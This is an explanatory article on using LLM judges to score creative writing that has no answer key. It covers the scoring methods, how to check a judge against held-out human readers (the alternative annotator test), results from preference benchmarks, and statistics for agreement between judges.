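# LLM judges for writing with no answer key: measuring their agreement and what correlated judges are worth

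## What an LLM judge does and what replaces an answer key

An LLM judge is a large language model (LLM), a program that generates text, used in place of a human reader to evaluate writing. It reads one piece and returns a score, or reads two and picks the better one. Developers use LLM judges to compare models, to check whether a new version writes better than the last, and to supply the reward signal when they train a model. They do this because human readers are slow and expensive, and much of what people ask of language models needs a reader to judge it. *Rubric Curriculum RL* (Motwani, Krishnan and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that 56.4 per cent of real use is open-ended, such as stories, advice, brainstorming and explanations.

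Some evaluators use one LLM judge, and others use a panel of several judges that score the same texts. They then combine the panel's scores, most simply by averaging them.

### Three ways to score a story

Suppose the prompt is to write the opening of a story, in under fifty words, in which a man takes a borrowed ladder back to his neighbour, who must be at home. Two models reply. (The texts and their scores are inventions, for illustration.)

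> Text A: Dunmore carried the ladder back on a Sunday, when he knew they would be at church. He leaned it against the wrong side of the shed, thought about it, and moved it. There was a light on in the kitchen.
>
> Text B: The ladder was heavy with all the seasons it had witnessed, and as Paul walked through the golden hush of evening he felt that he was returning not only wood and nails but some quiet part of himself.

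| Method | Text A | Text B |
|---|---|---|
| Pointwise: one score from 1 to 10 | 6 | 8 |
| Pairwise: which is better? | | chosen |
| Rubric, requirements: length, ladder, neighbour at home | 1, 1, 0.5 | 1, 1, 0 |
| Rubric, quality from 1 to 5: craft, structure, originality, genre, characterisation | 4, 4, 4, 3, 4 | 3, 3, 2, 4, 2 |

In pointwise scoring, the judge sees one text at a time. A sample prompt in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), a textbook, instructs the judge to rate a response for helpfulness, accuracy and clarity, writing out its reasoning before giving a whole number from 1 to 10. Those criteria suit an answer to a question about tax law, but a story needs others, and whoever chooses them partly decides what counts as good writing.

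In pairwise scoring, the judge reads two texts and picks the better one. Software then converts the wins and losses into a rating for each model, commonly on the Elo scale used in chess. A model rated d points above another should win a share of 1/(1 + 10^(−d/400)) of their comparisons. Ratings are meaningful only within the pool of models that produced them. On a fiction benchmark where the untrained model was rated 1000, Motwani and colleagues report a rating of 1181 for their trained model. The formula gives a win rate of 74 per cent for that gap, and they report 73.9 per cent.

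A rubric breaks the judgement into separate criteria. The one in the table follows *The Effects of Incremental Instruction Delivery on Language-Model Creative Writing* (2026), in which the judge marks each explicit requirement of the task as 0, 0.5 or 1 and rates five qualities of the writing separately. Text B, which leaves out the neighbour, would lose marks for that requirement but could still score higher for its prose. A judge can also use a rubric with either of the other methods, for example by comparing two texts one criterion at a time.

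In the invented scores, Text B wins on the single number and in the direct comparison, but Text A wins on the rubric. The methods can disagree even when the same model is the judge, because each method uses a different question.

Rubric and pairwise scoring also differ in price and in how well they separate models. EQ-Bench, a family of leaderboards that Samuel J. Paech created, offers both for its test of emotional intelligence. A rubric pass costs about $1.50 in judging fees and works with a single model. A pairwise pass costs $10 to $20 and needs other models to compare against, but it separates models much better, especially near the top. Lech Mazur's story benchmark, in which models must work ten assigned elements into a short story, used to have a panel of LLM judges score each story from 0 to 10 but now uses pairwise comparison. Epoch AI's *Lech Mazur Writing* page keeps the old scores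 as they stood in August 2025 because the new relative ratings can't be put on the same scale.

### What is missing, and what stands in for it

A judge of mathematics has something to check against. In *RealMath-Eval* (2026), the judge scores a student's solution against a reference answer, and the hard part is dealing with missing steps and partial credit. If the judge passes a proof with a gap, anyone who can follow the proof can show the mistake. Some creativity tests also have answer keys. The Remote Associates Test gives three words, such as cottage, swiss and cake, and asks for the one word that goes with all of them (cheese).

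Nobody can show in this way that 8 is the wrong score for Text B. If a critic calls the seasons and the golden hush padding, another reader can reply that they liked them. We can show only that some readers, under some instructions, rate the text lower than others do.

When there is no answer key, evaluators use a substitute, which is sometimes another model. For one experiment, Motwani and colleagues define a text's quality as the score a stronger external model gives it, and they treat the verdicts of OpenAI's GPT-5.2 as ground truth. That definition is workable for training, but it leaves open whether GPT-5.2 judges quality well. The substitute that matters here is the human reference, meaning people's ratings or preferences, and Motwani and colleagues also collected some of these.

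Having an answer key doesn't guarantee that a test measures writing, though. In *Do Semantic Distance Tests Actually Predict Creativity in LLMs?*, Schapiro, Gladstone and colleagues (2026) checked whether short creativity tests predict how well models do on creative writing benchmarks. Scores on the Remote Associates Test, which has right answers, correlated with those benchmarks, but the correlation was not statistically significant after controlling for general ability. This suggests that the test mostly measures something other than writing.

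### Whose judgement counts

The human judgments that replace an answer key could come from average readers. On Chatbot Arena, a public site, users submit creative writing prompts and vote on two models' replies. Surge AI, which sells human evaluation and so has an interest in the answer, objects that these voters often spend only a few seconds on a pair. It says they reward confident prose and miss inconsistencies, giving the example of a character who sits down in a diner booth and later falls out of a chair. Its own leaderboard, Hemingway-bench, uses expert creative writers who read more slowly.

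The trained expert is therefore a second candidate, and the intended audience is a third. A bedtime story for five-year-olds can please its audience even if it bores an editor, and an advertisement has to persuade customers. There is also a case against averaging readers' judgments at all. The essay *Towards Benchmarking LLM Diversity & Creativity* criticises research on preferences for predicting mass popularity and treating individual taste as noise. Its example is a study of simple summaries where people disagreed up to 35 per cent of the time, which the researchers took as a reason to use LLM judges. The essay argues that the disagreement itself was worth modelling. That seems right for a tool that writes for one person. A public leaderboard has to aggregate somehow, and it should name the group whose taste it aggregates.

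An evaluator has to choose whose preferences the judge should match before measuring anything. If hurried voters prefer Text B and editors prefer Text A, a judge that picks B is accurate against the voters and inaccurate against the editors. An evaluator who collects several sets of ratings and then picks the one that best matches the judge has measured very little. The judge's instructions also set a target, even if unintentionally. *Creativity Benchmark* (2025), a study of marketing ideas, warns that prompts rewarding clarity, brevity and structure favour particular models, including OpenAI's o3. It advises stating what the judge is for and publishing the score on each criterion as well as the ranks.

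### Correlation, reliability and validity

Correlation is the usual measure of how closely two sets of scores move together. To calculate it, we find how far the judge's score for each text is above or below the judge's average, and do the same for the readers' score. We multiply the two differences for each text, average the products over all the texts, and divide by both standard deviations (the typical size of each difference). The result, r, runs from −1 to 1. At 1 the two sets rise and fall in perfect proportion, and at 0 they have no linear relationship. Spearman's ρ is the same calculation using ranks instead of scores.

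Reliability is how consistent the scores would be if the same judge, or a similar panel, scored the same writing again. Validity is how closely the scores track the human reference, and evaluators usually report it as a correlation.

A measurement can be reliable and still wrong. If a bathroom scale always reads three kilos too high, a person who weighs 70 kilos will see 73 every time. A second scale from the same faulty batch will also show 73. The two scales agree because they share a fault, but someone who owned only those two could take the agreement as confirmation that the reading is correct.

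Repeated judging has the same limit. On the fiction benchmark that Motwani and colleagues use, GPT-5.2 judges each of 40 pairs of stories seven times, for 280 comparisons. The repeats average out chance variation in its answers but don't remove a preference it shows every time.

People usually report validity as a correlation (r), which doesn't detect a constant error. The readings from a scale that adds three kilos to everyone's weight still have a correlation of 1 with the true weights, because the order and the gaps stay the same. *POLARIS* (2026), a project that trains small models to write long stories, re-ran two evaluations with a judge from a different company. On one of them, the new judge scored the quality of every model's writing 15 to 21 points lower but left the ranking unchanged.

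Such an offset is harmless for ranking, but it causes problems when someone applies a cut-off ("publish anything above 7") or compares scores from different judges. The second problem arose in *The Effects of Incremental Instruction Delivery on Language-Model Creative Writing*, where Claude Sonnet 5 scored most of the early responses, GPT-5.6-Terra scored most of the rest, and a few matched pairs had a different judge on each side. The researchers repeated the analysis on the 914 pairs that had the same judge on both sides, and their main conclusions held.

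Errors that depend on the text do more damage. For example, three judges with different faults might judge four stories, two ornate and two full of dialogue.

| Story | Readers' average | Judge P: adds 3 to everything | Judge Q: adds 3 to ornate prose | Judge R: adds 3 to dialogue | Average of Q and R |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, ornate | 4 | 7 | 7 | 4 | 5.5 |
| 2, dialogue | 5 | 8 | 5 | 8 | 6.5 |
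| 3, ornate | 6 | 9 | 9 | 6 | 7.5 |
| 4, dialogue | 7 | 10 | 7 | 10 | 8.5 |
| Correlation with readers | | 1.00 | 0.32 | 0.80 | 1.00 |

Judge P is off by the same amount on every story, like a miscalibrated bathroom scale. Judge Q is off by that amount on only half the stories, and its validity drops to 0.32.

### Why evaluators add judges, and when it works

The last column of the table shows why panels can help. Judge Q overrates ornate prose and Judge R overrates dialogue, but their average puts the four stories in the same order as the readers' scores, with the same spacing. The errors cancel exactly only because the example makes the two faults fall on opposite stories. Averaging reduces unrelated errors but doesn't eliminate them. If k judges make unrelated errors of equal typical size, the variance of the averaged error (its mean squared size, leaving aside any constant offset) is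 1/k of a single judge's.

If Judge R is replaced with a second judge that also adds three points to ornate prose, the two judges agree perfectly, with a correlation of 1. Their average is the same as either one's score alone, so its correlation with the readers stays at 0.32. Adding more judges of the same kind would not change this. More judges help only if their quirks differ, and when the quirks partly overlap, the gain can be calculated.

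Some biases are specific to individual models. *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (2026) treats rubric scoring as a multiple-choice question in which the judge picks one of the listed scores. Across six judges and four datasets, a score's position in the list affected how often the judge picked it, and the pattern differed between models. Averaging scores across a panel could reduce this bias. Shuffling the list could too, and it is cheaper and needs only one judge. Neither method would remove a preference for ornate prose that several models had learned from similar training.

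### EQ-Bench, a leaderboard with one judge

EQ-Bench is a useful case because its results are public and it openly relies on a single judge. Its third version tests emotional intelligence through role-play, with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7 as the default judge. The judge compares two models' replies on eight criteria, including empathy, depth of insight and social dexterity. The first limitation listed in the project's notes is its reliance on one judge that may be biased.

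The companion leaderboard for creative writing also uses one judge at a time. In June 2024 EQ-Bench replaced Claude 3 Opus with Claude 3.5 Sonnet as the judge and dropped some prompts that no longer distinguished between models. Because both changes were made at once, a shift in a model's score between the two versions cannot be attributed to either change alone. In May 2026 Schapiro and colleagues described the leaderboard as having 32 prompts, covering humour, romance, spatial awareness and unusual perspectives, with a Claude Sonnet model comparing pairs of responses against nine criteria. Anthropic makes every judge named here, and its models are among those that people want ranked.

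Paech evaluates models as judges with a separate test, Judgemark, in which they score writing from 19 models on 36 narrow criteria. The results table in EQ-Bench's *Emotional Intelligence Benchmark for LLMs* has columns for a judge's bias towards itself and towards its own family, meaning models from the same developer or built on the same base.

Other researchers have run the creative writing test with different judges. Motwani and colleagues used three, to guard against the biases of any one judge, and found gains for their trained model across judges. *POLARIS* tested five models with two judges from different companies, using 5,760 comparisons for each judge. Both judges ranked the models in the same order, and the correlation between their ratings was 0.99. The correlation was 0.95 on a second benchmark, LongBench-Write, but part of that benchmark's combined score comes from a word count,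 which is the same whichever judge is used.

These reruns make it less likely that the rankings depend on one model's quirks. But five models is a small set, and models with the same biases could also produce scores that correlate at 0.99. Human readers are needed to tell whether the models agree because they judge the writing accurately or because they share biases.

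## Checking one judge against human readers

To check whether an LLM judge scores writing as people would, an evaluator asks people to rate a sample of the same texts and compares the scores. The sample can be small, usually 50 to 150 texts. It is harder to choose the readers, collect enough ratings of each text, and decide how closely the scores must match.

### Collecting the ratings

The readers should come from the group that the judge has to match, and the choice of group can reverse the result. SummEval, a set of 1,600 news summaries, has ratings from three experts in summarisation and five crowd workers. *LLM Judges Can Encode More About Summary Quality Than Their Scores Report* (Haldar, Cho and colleagues, 2026) reports that the crowd workers' agreement with the experts on fluency was −0.39 on Krippendorff's α, where 1 is perfect agreement, 0 is the level expected by chance, and negative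 values mean systematic disagreement. The crowd workers also gave each summary similar scores on all four criteria, whereas the experts told the criteria apart.

The two LLM judges in that study, Gemma 3 and Qwen 3.5, agreed with the experts at 0.48 to 0.64 on coherence, consistency and relevance. On fluency, their agreement was also below zero, at −0.42 and −0.11. The instructions may partly explain this, because the rubric asked for text without formatting problems and every summary in the set is in lower case. Haldar and colleagues then trained simple classifiers on the models' internal activations (the numbers a model computes just before it gives its score). These classifiers predicted the experts' fluency ratings with an agreement of 0.56 and 0.60. So a judge's scores can disagree with the experts' even when its activations contain the information needed to predict their ratings. Rewriting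 the prompt, or calibrating the scores on some human ratings, is worth trying before discarding the model.

Readers should rate the texts independently, using the same criteria and scale as the judge, without knowing whether a person or a model wrote them. Each text needs several readers, because with only one rating per text, you can't tell a judge's mistake from a reader's unusual taste. Three ratings per text is a practical minimum, and both statistical tests below require it.

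In pairwise scoring, the evaluator should run the judge on each pair twice, once in each order, and average the two results. A judge that always picks the first text will then be right exactly half the time, regardless of the pairs' original order.

### Comparing the judge with a held-out reader

The usual next step is to combine the readers' ratings of each text, for example by taking their average or median, and to correlate the judge's scores with the combined ratings. A correlation of 0.5 means little by itself, because individual readers also disagree with the combined ratings. On a difficult set of stories, a careful reader might not do better than 0.5 either.

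To get a human baseline for the judge, we score each reader the same way we score the judge. We take one reader out, pool the other readers' ratings, and measure how well that reader agrees with the pooled label. We repeat this for every reader.

A common shortcut favours the judge by comparing its agreement with the pooled label to the readers' agreement with one another. Pooling averages out the readers' individual quirks, which gives the judge a steadier target than a single reader's ratings. *When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (He, Shan and colleagues, 2026) showed how much difference this makes, using 400 commit messages (the short notes in which programmers describe a change to their code). Six people rated how well each message described what had changed and why. The judge was GPT-4, and the figures are values of Krippendorff's α.

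| Criterion | GPT-4 with the pooled label | Raters with one another | Held-out rater with the others' pooled label |
|---|---|---|---|
| What changed | 0.41 | 0.57 | 0.65 |
| Why it changed | 0.75 | 0.69 | 0.78 |

On the second criterion, GPT-4 seems to beat the human raters if we compare 0.75 with 0.69, but it scores slightly below the held-out rater. He et al. also ran three newer models, Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5. All three scored below the held-out rater on both criteria, with 0.45 to 0.54 on the first and 0.60 to 0.64 on the second. Commit messages are very different from fiction, but the flaw in the shortcut is arithmetical, so it applies to stories too.

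The comparison is still slightly uneven, because the judge is compared with a label pooled from six people and the held-out rater with one pooled from five. An evaluator can fix this by scoring both against the label from the same five people.

### The alternative annotator test

*The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) turns the held-out comparison into a test with a yes-or-no answer.

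1. At least three readers rate the same 50 to 100 texts, and the judge rates them too.
2. Set one reader aside. For each text, measure how far the judge's score is from the remaining readers' scores, and how far the absent reader's score is from them. For numerical ratings, the distance is the root mean squared error: square the differences, average them and take the square root. For choices such as "A or B", use the share of remaining readers who made the same choice.
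3. Give the judge a point for every text on which it is at least as close to the others as the absent reader is. Give the reader a point for every text on which they are at least as close as the judge. On a tie, both get a point.
4. Divide each total by the number of texts. This gives the judge's share, ρ_judge, and the reader's share, ρ_reader.
5. Use a paired t-test to check whether ρ_judge is significantly greater than ρ_reader − ε. The margin ε is an allowance for the fact that the judge is cheaper. Calderon and colleagues set it at 0.2 when the readers are experts, 0.15 for skilled annotators and 0.1 for crowd workers.
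6. Repeat with each reader set aside in turn, and correct the results for the number of tests. The judge passes if it wins against at least half of the readers.

Suppose three readers give a story 7, 5 and 6, and the judge gives it 6. If we set aside the reader who gave 7, the judge's distance from the other two is 0.71 and the reader's is 1.58, so the judge gets the point. The same happens if we set aside the reader who gave 5. The reader who gave 6 ties with the judge, so both get a point.

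Suppose that over 100 stories the judge is closer than one of the readers on 42, the reader is closer on 38, and they tie on 20. The judge's share is 0.62 and the reader's is 0.58. With the expert margin of 0.2, the judge wins (p is about 0.004). With the crowd margin of 0.1, it doesn't (p is about 0.06). Since the same scores can pass or fail depending on the margin, the evaluator should fix it before seeing the results. The margin allows for the judge's lower price, so a judge can win while being somewhat worse than the reader.

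Calderon and colleagues prove that, for numerical ratings, the best judge on this test gives each text the average of the readers' ratings. A judge that shared one reader's distinctive taste could therefore fail, even if it would work well in a writing tool for that reader.

Calderon and colleagues tried six models on ten datasets, and on nine of them at least one model passed with some form of prompt. None of the datasets consists of stories. Their results on SummEval show why the correlation still belongs in the report. A small Mistral model had the highest average share of points, 0.62, but a correlation of only 0.12 with the readers. GPT-4o had the highest correlation, 0.54, and a share of 0.48. They attribute this partly to the ratings bunching together. If most texts get a 5, a judge that gives nearly everything a 5 will usually be close to the readers without telling good texts from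 bad ones.

The test assumes that the same readers rate all the texts, which is often impractical with long stories. *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) adapts it for cases where different readers rate different texts. It draws three human ratings for each text, replaces one with the judge's, and checks whether agreement within the trio falls. It repeats this on many random resamples of the texts. The judge passes if disagreement rises by reliably less than 10 per cent. For example, if agreement in the human trios is 0.30, their disagreement is 0.70, so agreement in the trios that include the judge must be reliably above 0.23.

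About 100 texts are often enough for the test. Omar and colleagues tested 18 models on 20 datasets of text, images, audio and video, and with their default prompt the judges passed in 71 of 201 combinations of model and dataset. The result depended mostly on the task: every judge passed on a set of restaurant reviews, and none passed on a set about persuasion. They advise against running the test when the human readers' own agreement is below 0.2, because a judge that answers at random can start to pass when that agreement is below 0.1. Most of their datasets of preferences between generated outputs were below 0.2. Anyone evaluating creative writing should therefore calculate the readers' agreement before testing any judge.

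### How often judges pick the text that readers preferred

For creative writing, most of the evidence comes from pairs of texts where people have already favoured one. *LitBench* (Fein, Russo and colleagues, 2025) takes its pairs from r/WritingPrompts, a Reddit forum where people post stories in answer to a prompt and readers upvote the ones they like. The story with more upvotes counts as the better one. Raw upvotes are a poor guide, so Fein and colleagues dropped stories with fewer than ten upvotes and pairs whose totals differed by less than 25 per cent. They also kept only pairs in which the winner was posted later, because early posts have more time to collect votes. The longer story still won 65 per cent of the time, so they removed pairs until shorter and longer stories won equally often, which left 2,480 pairs for testing.

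The best untrained judge, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, picked the winner in 73 per cent of these pairs. Other leading models of the time scored around 70 per cent, and small open models 56 to 60 per cent. Fein and colleagues also trained reward models, which learn from people's choices how to score a text, on another 43,827 pairs from the forum. In the simplest version, training minimises −log σ(r₁ − r₂), where r₁ and r₂ are the scores of the preferred story and the other story, and σ is the logistic function, which turns the score difference into a probability. The best reward model reached 78 per cent.

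Some of that advantage may come from familiarity with Reddit. When Fein and colleagues read 50 of the pairs, they found that winning stories often had a twist or a surprising joke, and a model trained on the forum's votes can learn to favor those. They therefore tried a reward model on new stories by GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o, and 46 crowd workers compared the stories it ranked best and worst out of 64 for each prompt. Fein and colleagues report that the rankings agreed with the workers' preferences. But telling the best of 64 stories from the worst is easier than most leaderboard comparisons.

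Ying, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Correctness*, wanted pairs of texts that differ in style and originality, not in mistakes. Their benchmark, WritingPreferenceBench, has 1,200 English and 600 Chinese pairs, covering fiction, poetry, scripts, advertising and other genres. Twenty language models wrote the texts, and an automatic filter removed about 15 per cent of them for bad grammar, factual errors or ignoring the prompt. Eleven annotators, each with eight hours of training, scored the rest from 0 to 3. The benchmark kept a pair if at least two of three annotators preferred the same text, the scores differed by at least one point, and the lengths were not too far apart.

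Fourteen LLM judges averaged 53.9 per cent on these pairs, where guessing would give 50. Ying and colleagues describe this as no better than chance, which is true only of the average. On 1,200 pairs, a judge that guessed would rarely score more than three points from 50. The best judge in English, Doubao-1.5-Pro, scored 68.7 per cent, and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 65.7. On the 600 Chinese pairs, OpenAI's o3 scored 42.0 per cent, which is too low to be guesswork and means it tended to prefer the texts that the annotators liked less.

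The highest score, 81.8 per cent in English, came from RM-R1-Qwen2.5-7B, a small reward model that writes out its reasoning before choosing. Ying and colleagues conclude that judging style requires explicit reasoning, but the evidence is thin. Two other reward models of the same type scored 56.8 and 62.5 per cent in English, and LLM judges with extra reasoning did no better than those without it. On LitBench, training a reward model to explain its reasoning before choosing lowered its score to 72 per cent.

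Some of the other figures in WritingPreferenceBench need care:

- The table of reward models has almost the same English row for two unrelated models, AceMath-7B and Skywork-Gemma-2-27B. Nine of the ten numbers are identical, including the average of 46.8 per cent. One row is probably a copying error, and nobody should rely on either until the researchers correct it.
- The match in length is loose. In English, the preferred texts average 1,450 words and the others 840, although the medians are closer, at 962 and 792. It would help to know how well a rule of always picking the longer text would do.
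- The scores for single genres rest on very few pairs. Gemini 2.5 Pro's 80.0 per cent on English poetry and 34.8 per cent on scripts correspond to about 20 right out of 25 and 8 out of 23.

Chen, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation*, ran newer judges on 263 of the same pairs as part of a larger benchmark, LongJudgeBench. They showed each pair in both orders and recorded how often a judge picked the same position both times, and so chose a different text each time. Each of those pairs contributes one right and one wrong verdict, so we can work out how often the judge was right on the remaining pairs, where it chose the same text both times. The last column gives that figure, leaving aside ties and failed runs.

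| Judge | Agreed with the annotators | Picked the same position both times | Agreed, when the verdict survived the swap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B, with reasoning | 63.9% | 21.3% | 68% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 58.4% | 62.0% | 72% |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 55.9% | 10.6% | 57% |
| GPT-5.2 | 52.7% | 46.0% | 55% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 51.1% | 78.7% | 55% |

Similar overall scores can have different causes. DeepSeek-V4-Flash contradicted itself on most pairs but was usually right when it didn't, so an evaluator could use it by treating the contradictory verdicts as ties. Kimi-K2.6 hardly ever contradicted itself but was right only slightly more than half the time.

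GPT-5.2 scored 52.7 per cent on these pairs, which is consistent with guessing given a margin of error of about four points. A rubric raised its score to 57.2 per cent, but none of the other judges in the table gained from one. Motwani and colleagues, whose work was described earlier, used GPT-5.2's verdicts as ground truth for fiction. They used different stories, so this result doesn't refute theirs, but it shows why a model's verdicts need checking before they become the standard. Models released since then need the same check, and an evaluator can use the same pairs for it.

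### Why the benchmarks give such different figures

The best LLM judge in one study agreed with people 73 per cent of the time, and the best of fourteen judges in another agreed 68.7 per cent of the time. The second study also reports 53.9 per cent agreement, but that is an average over all fourteen judges, so it isn't comparable with the first study's 73 per cent. The pairs also differ between the studies in several ways.

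| | LitBench | WritingPreferenceBench |
|---|---|---|
| Who wrote the texts | People on Reddit | 20 language models |
| Who chose the better one | Forum users, by upvoting | Trained annotators |
| Screening for mistakes | None beyond upvotes and length | Automatic filter, then annotators |
| Length | Shorter and longer texts win equally often | Preferred texts are longer on average |
| Best untrained judge | 73% | 68.7% in English |

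Upvotes pool the reactions of many people, so a story with a clear lead probably has broad appeal. A label in WritingPreferenceBench, however, can reflect the preference of only two annotators out of three. If the third preferred the other text, an annotator picked at random from the three would agree with the label only two-thirds of the time. A held-out annotator's score on the same pairs would therefore be a more realistic target for a judge than 100 per cent.

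Ying and colleagues offer a different explanation, that models mainly detect mistakes and have little basis for choosing between texts without them. This fits with reward models reaching as much as 95 per cent on RewardBench, a benchmark where the worse answer is often unsafe or factually wrong. It doesn't fully explain the higher scores on LitBench, because the losing stories in the pairs that Fein and colleagues read were more often dry or hard to follow than ungrammatical or incoherent.

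How the pairs are chosen also matters for training. When Fein and colleagues trained a small reward model on pairs that ignored posting time, its accuracy levelled off at 65 per cent. When the pairs accounted for posting time but not length, accuracy levelled off at 70 per cent and the model strongly preferred the longer story. Both accuracies were lower than with fully filtered pairs, even though the less filtered sets were many times larger.

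An evaluator should give most weight to the benchmark closest to the judge's task. Ranking amateur stories is closer to LitBench, while comparing two versions of a strong model is closer to WritingPreferenceBench, because both texts will be fluent and free of obvious mistakes.

### Scoring human and AI stories

Pairwise benchmarks don't show how well a judge does at pointwise scoring. Tutone, Franceschelli and Musolesi (2026), in *The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models*, tested pointwise scoring on 100 human stories from r/WritingPrompts and 100 stories by five models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The readers and the judge scored the stories from 1 to 5 on eleven qualities, without knowing who had written them.

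| Quality | Readers: human stories | Readers: AI stories | Judge: human stories | Judge: AI stories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Creativity | 3.16 | 3.27 | 4.90 | 5.00 |
| Originality | 3.13 | 3.18 | 4.68 | 5.00 |
| Novelty | 3.03 | 3.18 | 4.20 | 4.90 |
| Authenticity | 3.27 | 3.50 | 4.42 | 4.97 |
| Elaboration | 3.17 | 3.54 | 4.86 | 5.00 |

The readers rated the two groups about equally, giving the AI stories significantly higher marks only for authenticity and elaboration. The judge, Llama-3.3-70B, scored the AI stories higher on all eleven qualities. On six of them it gave every AI story a 5, so those scores can't be used to rank the AI stories. None of the five models was a Llama model, so the judge wasn't simply giving its own writing higher scores.

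Part of the difference in level may come from the wording of the scale. For the readers, 5 meant "excellent", while the judge's prompt defined it as clear, strong evidence of the quality being scored. A competent story can show clear evidence of originality without being excellent. The wording could explain why the judge's scores are high overall, but not why they are higher for AI stories.

The judge's scores did vary among the human stories, but they agreed only weakly with the readers' scores. Tutone and colleagues measured agreement with Kendall's τ, which runs from −1 to 1 and measures how far two sets of scores put the texts in the same order. It was 0.31 for elaboration, 0.23 for creativity and 0.01 for surprise. The readers' overall creativity scores correlated most strongly with novelty, originality and surprise, among other qualities, while the judge's correlated most strongly with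 elaboration and not at all with surprise.

These results come from one judge, which is no longer among the strongest models. The 115 readers also gave only 441 ratings, about 2.2 per story, so a story's average depends heavily on who read it. This lowers the correlation with any judge, even a good one. Over 90 per cent of the readers were native Italian speakers, and they could read the stories in AI-made Italian translations. Anyone who read a Reddit story in translation was partly rating an AI's prose, which may have narrowed the gap between the two groups of stories.

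*Art or Artifice?* (Chakrabarty and colleagues, 2024) adapted the Torrance Tests of Creative Thinking, a psychological test from the 1960s, into fourteen yes-or-no tests of a story. Ten expert writers applied them to 48 stories, some by professional authors and some by language models. The models' stories passed far fewer of the tests, which differs from the result in the study by Tutone and colleagues. The result for judges was similar to theirs, as none of the models tested as judges had a positive correlation with the experts. Chakrabarty and colleagues used professional authors instead of Reddit users, expert readers instead of mostly general ones, and much older models. Their evidence about models is now mainly of historical interest, but their method of breaking a story down into specific questions for experts remains useful.

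### When the readers disagree

An evaluator should measure agreement separately for texts that readers rate alike and texts that divide them, because a single figure mixes the two. A judge that contradicts readers who all agree has probably made a mistake, but when readers disagree, its score may be as defensible as any of theirs.

He and colleagues sorted their commit messages in this way. Each message received six ratings, on a five-point scale, for how well it explained the reason for the change. On half of the messages, the highest and lowest ratings were at least two points apart. The overall agreement of 0.69 did not show this, because agreement was 0.40 on those messages but perfect on the 21 per cent where all six raters gave the same score.

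Sorting texts by how much their raters disagreed, however, gives an advantage to anyone whose ratings played no part in the sorting, including the judge. Judges often seem to outperform people on the most disputed texts, but the raters are bound to look bad there because their own disagreement put those texts in the group. In a set of code summaries with three raters each, GPT-4-turbo's agreement with the pooled label was 0.41 to 0.45 on the summaries where all three raters gave different scores for content, while the raters' agreement with one another was close to zero.

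To check this, He and colleagues put a person in the judge's place. They held out one rater, selected the summaries on which the other two disagreed, and compared the held-out rater with those two. The held-out rater's lead over the human baseline was 0.48 on summaries of Java code and 0.39 on Python, while GPT-4-turbo's lead under the same conditions was 0.26 and 0.30. The judge's apparent superiority came from selecting texts on which the raters disagreed. With six or more readers, an evaluator can avoid this problem by using half of them to sort the texts and the other half to score the judge.

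Readers may also disagree because they belong to groups with different tastes. Omar and colleagues simulated a larger and a smaller group of raters, each with its own correct answers. A judge that followed the larger group usually passed their test, but one that followed the smaller group rarely did when the larger group dominated the pool. With a sample of forty romance fans and ten horror fans, a judge could pass by scoring every story as a romance fan would. If the horror fans matter, the evaluator needs enough of them to give each text at least three ratings, and should run the test on their ratings separately.

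## Measuring how far judges agree with one another

Human ratings usually cover only a sample of the texts. An evaluator who runs several LLM judges can compare their scores on every text without collecting more ratings, using a table with one row per text and one column per judge. But there are half a dozen statistics for agreement, and on the same table one can indicate perfect agreement while another is close to zero.

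### Six stories and three judges

Suppose three judges score six stories from 1 to 10.

| Story | Judge X | Judge Y | Judge Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 1 | 4 |
| 2 | 5 | 2 | 6 |
| 3 | 6 | 3 | 5 |
| 4 | 7 | 4 | 7 |
| 5 | 8 | 5 | 9 |
| 6 | 9 | 6 | 8 |

Judge Y gives every story three points fewer than Judge X but ranks them in the same order. Judge Z gives the same average score as X but reverses two pairs of stories that are next to each other in X's ranking.

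| Statistic | X and Y | X and Z |
|---|---|---|
| Same score | 0% | 33% |
| Cohen's κ, for "publish at 7 or above" | 0 | 1.00 |
| Krippendorff's α | 0.20 | 0.90 |
| Pearson's r and Spearman's ρ | 1.00 | 0.89 |
| Kendall's τ | 1.00 | 0.73 |
| Intraclass correlation, absolute agreement | 0.44 | 0.90 |
| Intraclass correlation, consistency | 1.00 | 0.89 |

If a magazine publishes every story that scores 7 or more, X and Z accept the same three stories and Y accepts none. *BenGER* (2026), a benchmark of legal reasoning in German, shows a similar offset between real judges. Swapping the judge kept 12 systems in the same order but changed their scores, and therefore the share of answers above the pass mark of 50 out of 100. *BenGER* therefore also reports pass rates with each judge's measured offset removed.

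### Percent agreement, kappa and alpha

Percent agreement is the share of texts on which two judges give the same answer. It suits pass-or-fail labels and choices between two texts. It is much less useful on a ten-point scale, because a gap of one point counts the same as a gap of nine. It also works poorly when whole-number ratings are compared with averages, because averages are often not whole numbers and exact matches are therefore rare. *Breaking Homogeneity* (2026) makes this kind of comparison, between an LLM judge's whole-number ratings of unusual uses for everyday objects and the average of several people's ratings.

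Chance can also inflate raw agreement. Haldar and Hockenmaier (2025), in *Rating Roulette*, give the example of two judges who each apply one label to 95 per cent of the texts. If they labelled at random in those proportions, they would still agree on 0.95² + 0.05² = 90.5 per cent of them, so an observed agreement of 90 per cent is slightly below what chance would produce. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) found that judges that called nearly everything safe had high raw agreement but much lower agreement after a correction for chance.

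Cohen's kappa includes that correction. If p₀ is the observed agreement and pₑ is the agreement expected from how often each judge uses each label, then κ = (p₀ − pₑ)/(1 − pₑ). Perfect agreement gives 1, and agreement at the level expected by chance gives 0. In the 95 per cent label example, κ is −0.05. In the magazine example, X and Y agree on half of the stories, the three that both reject. A judge that rejects everything would agree with X that often whatever the stories were like, so κ is 0.

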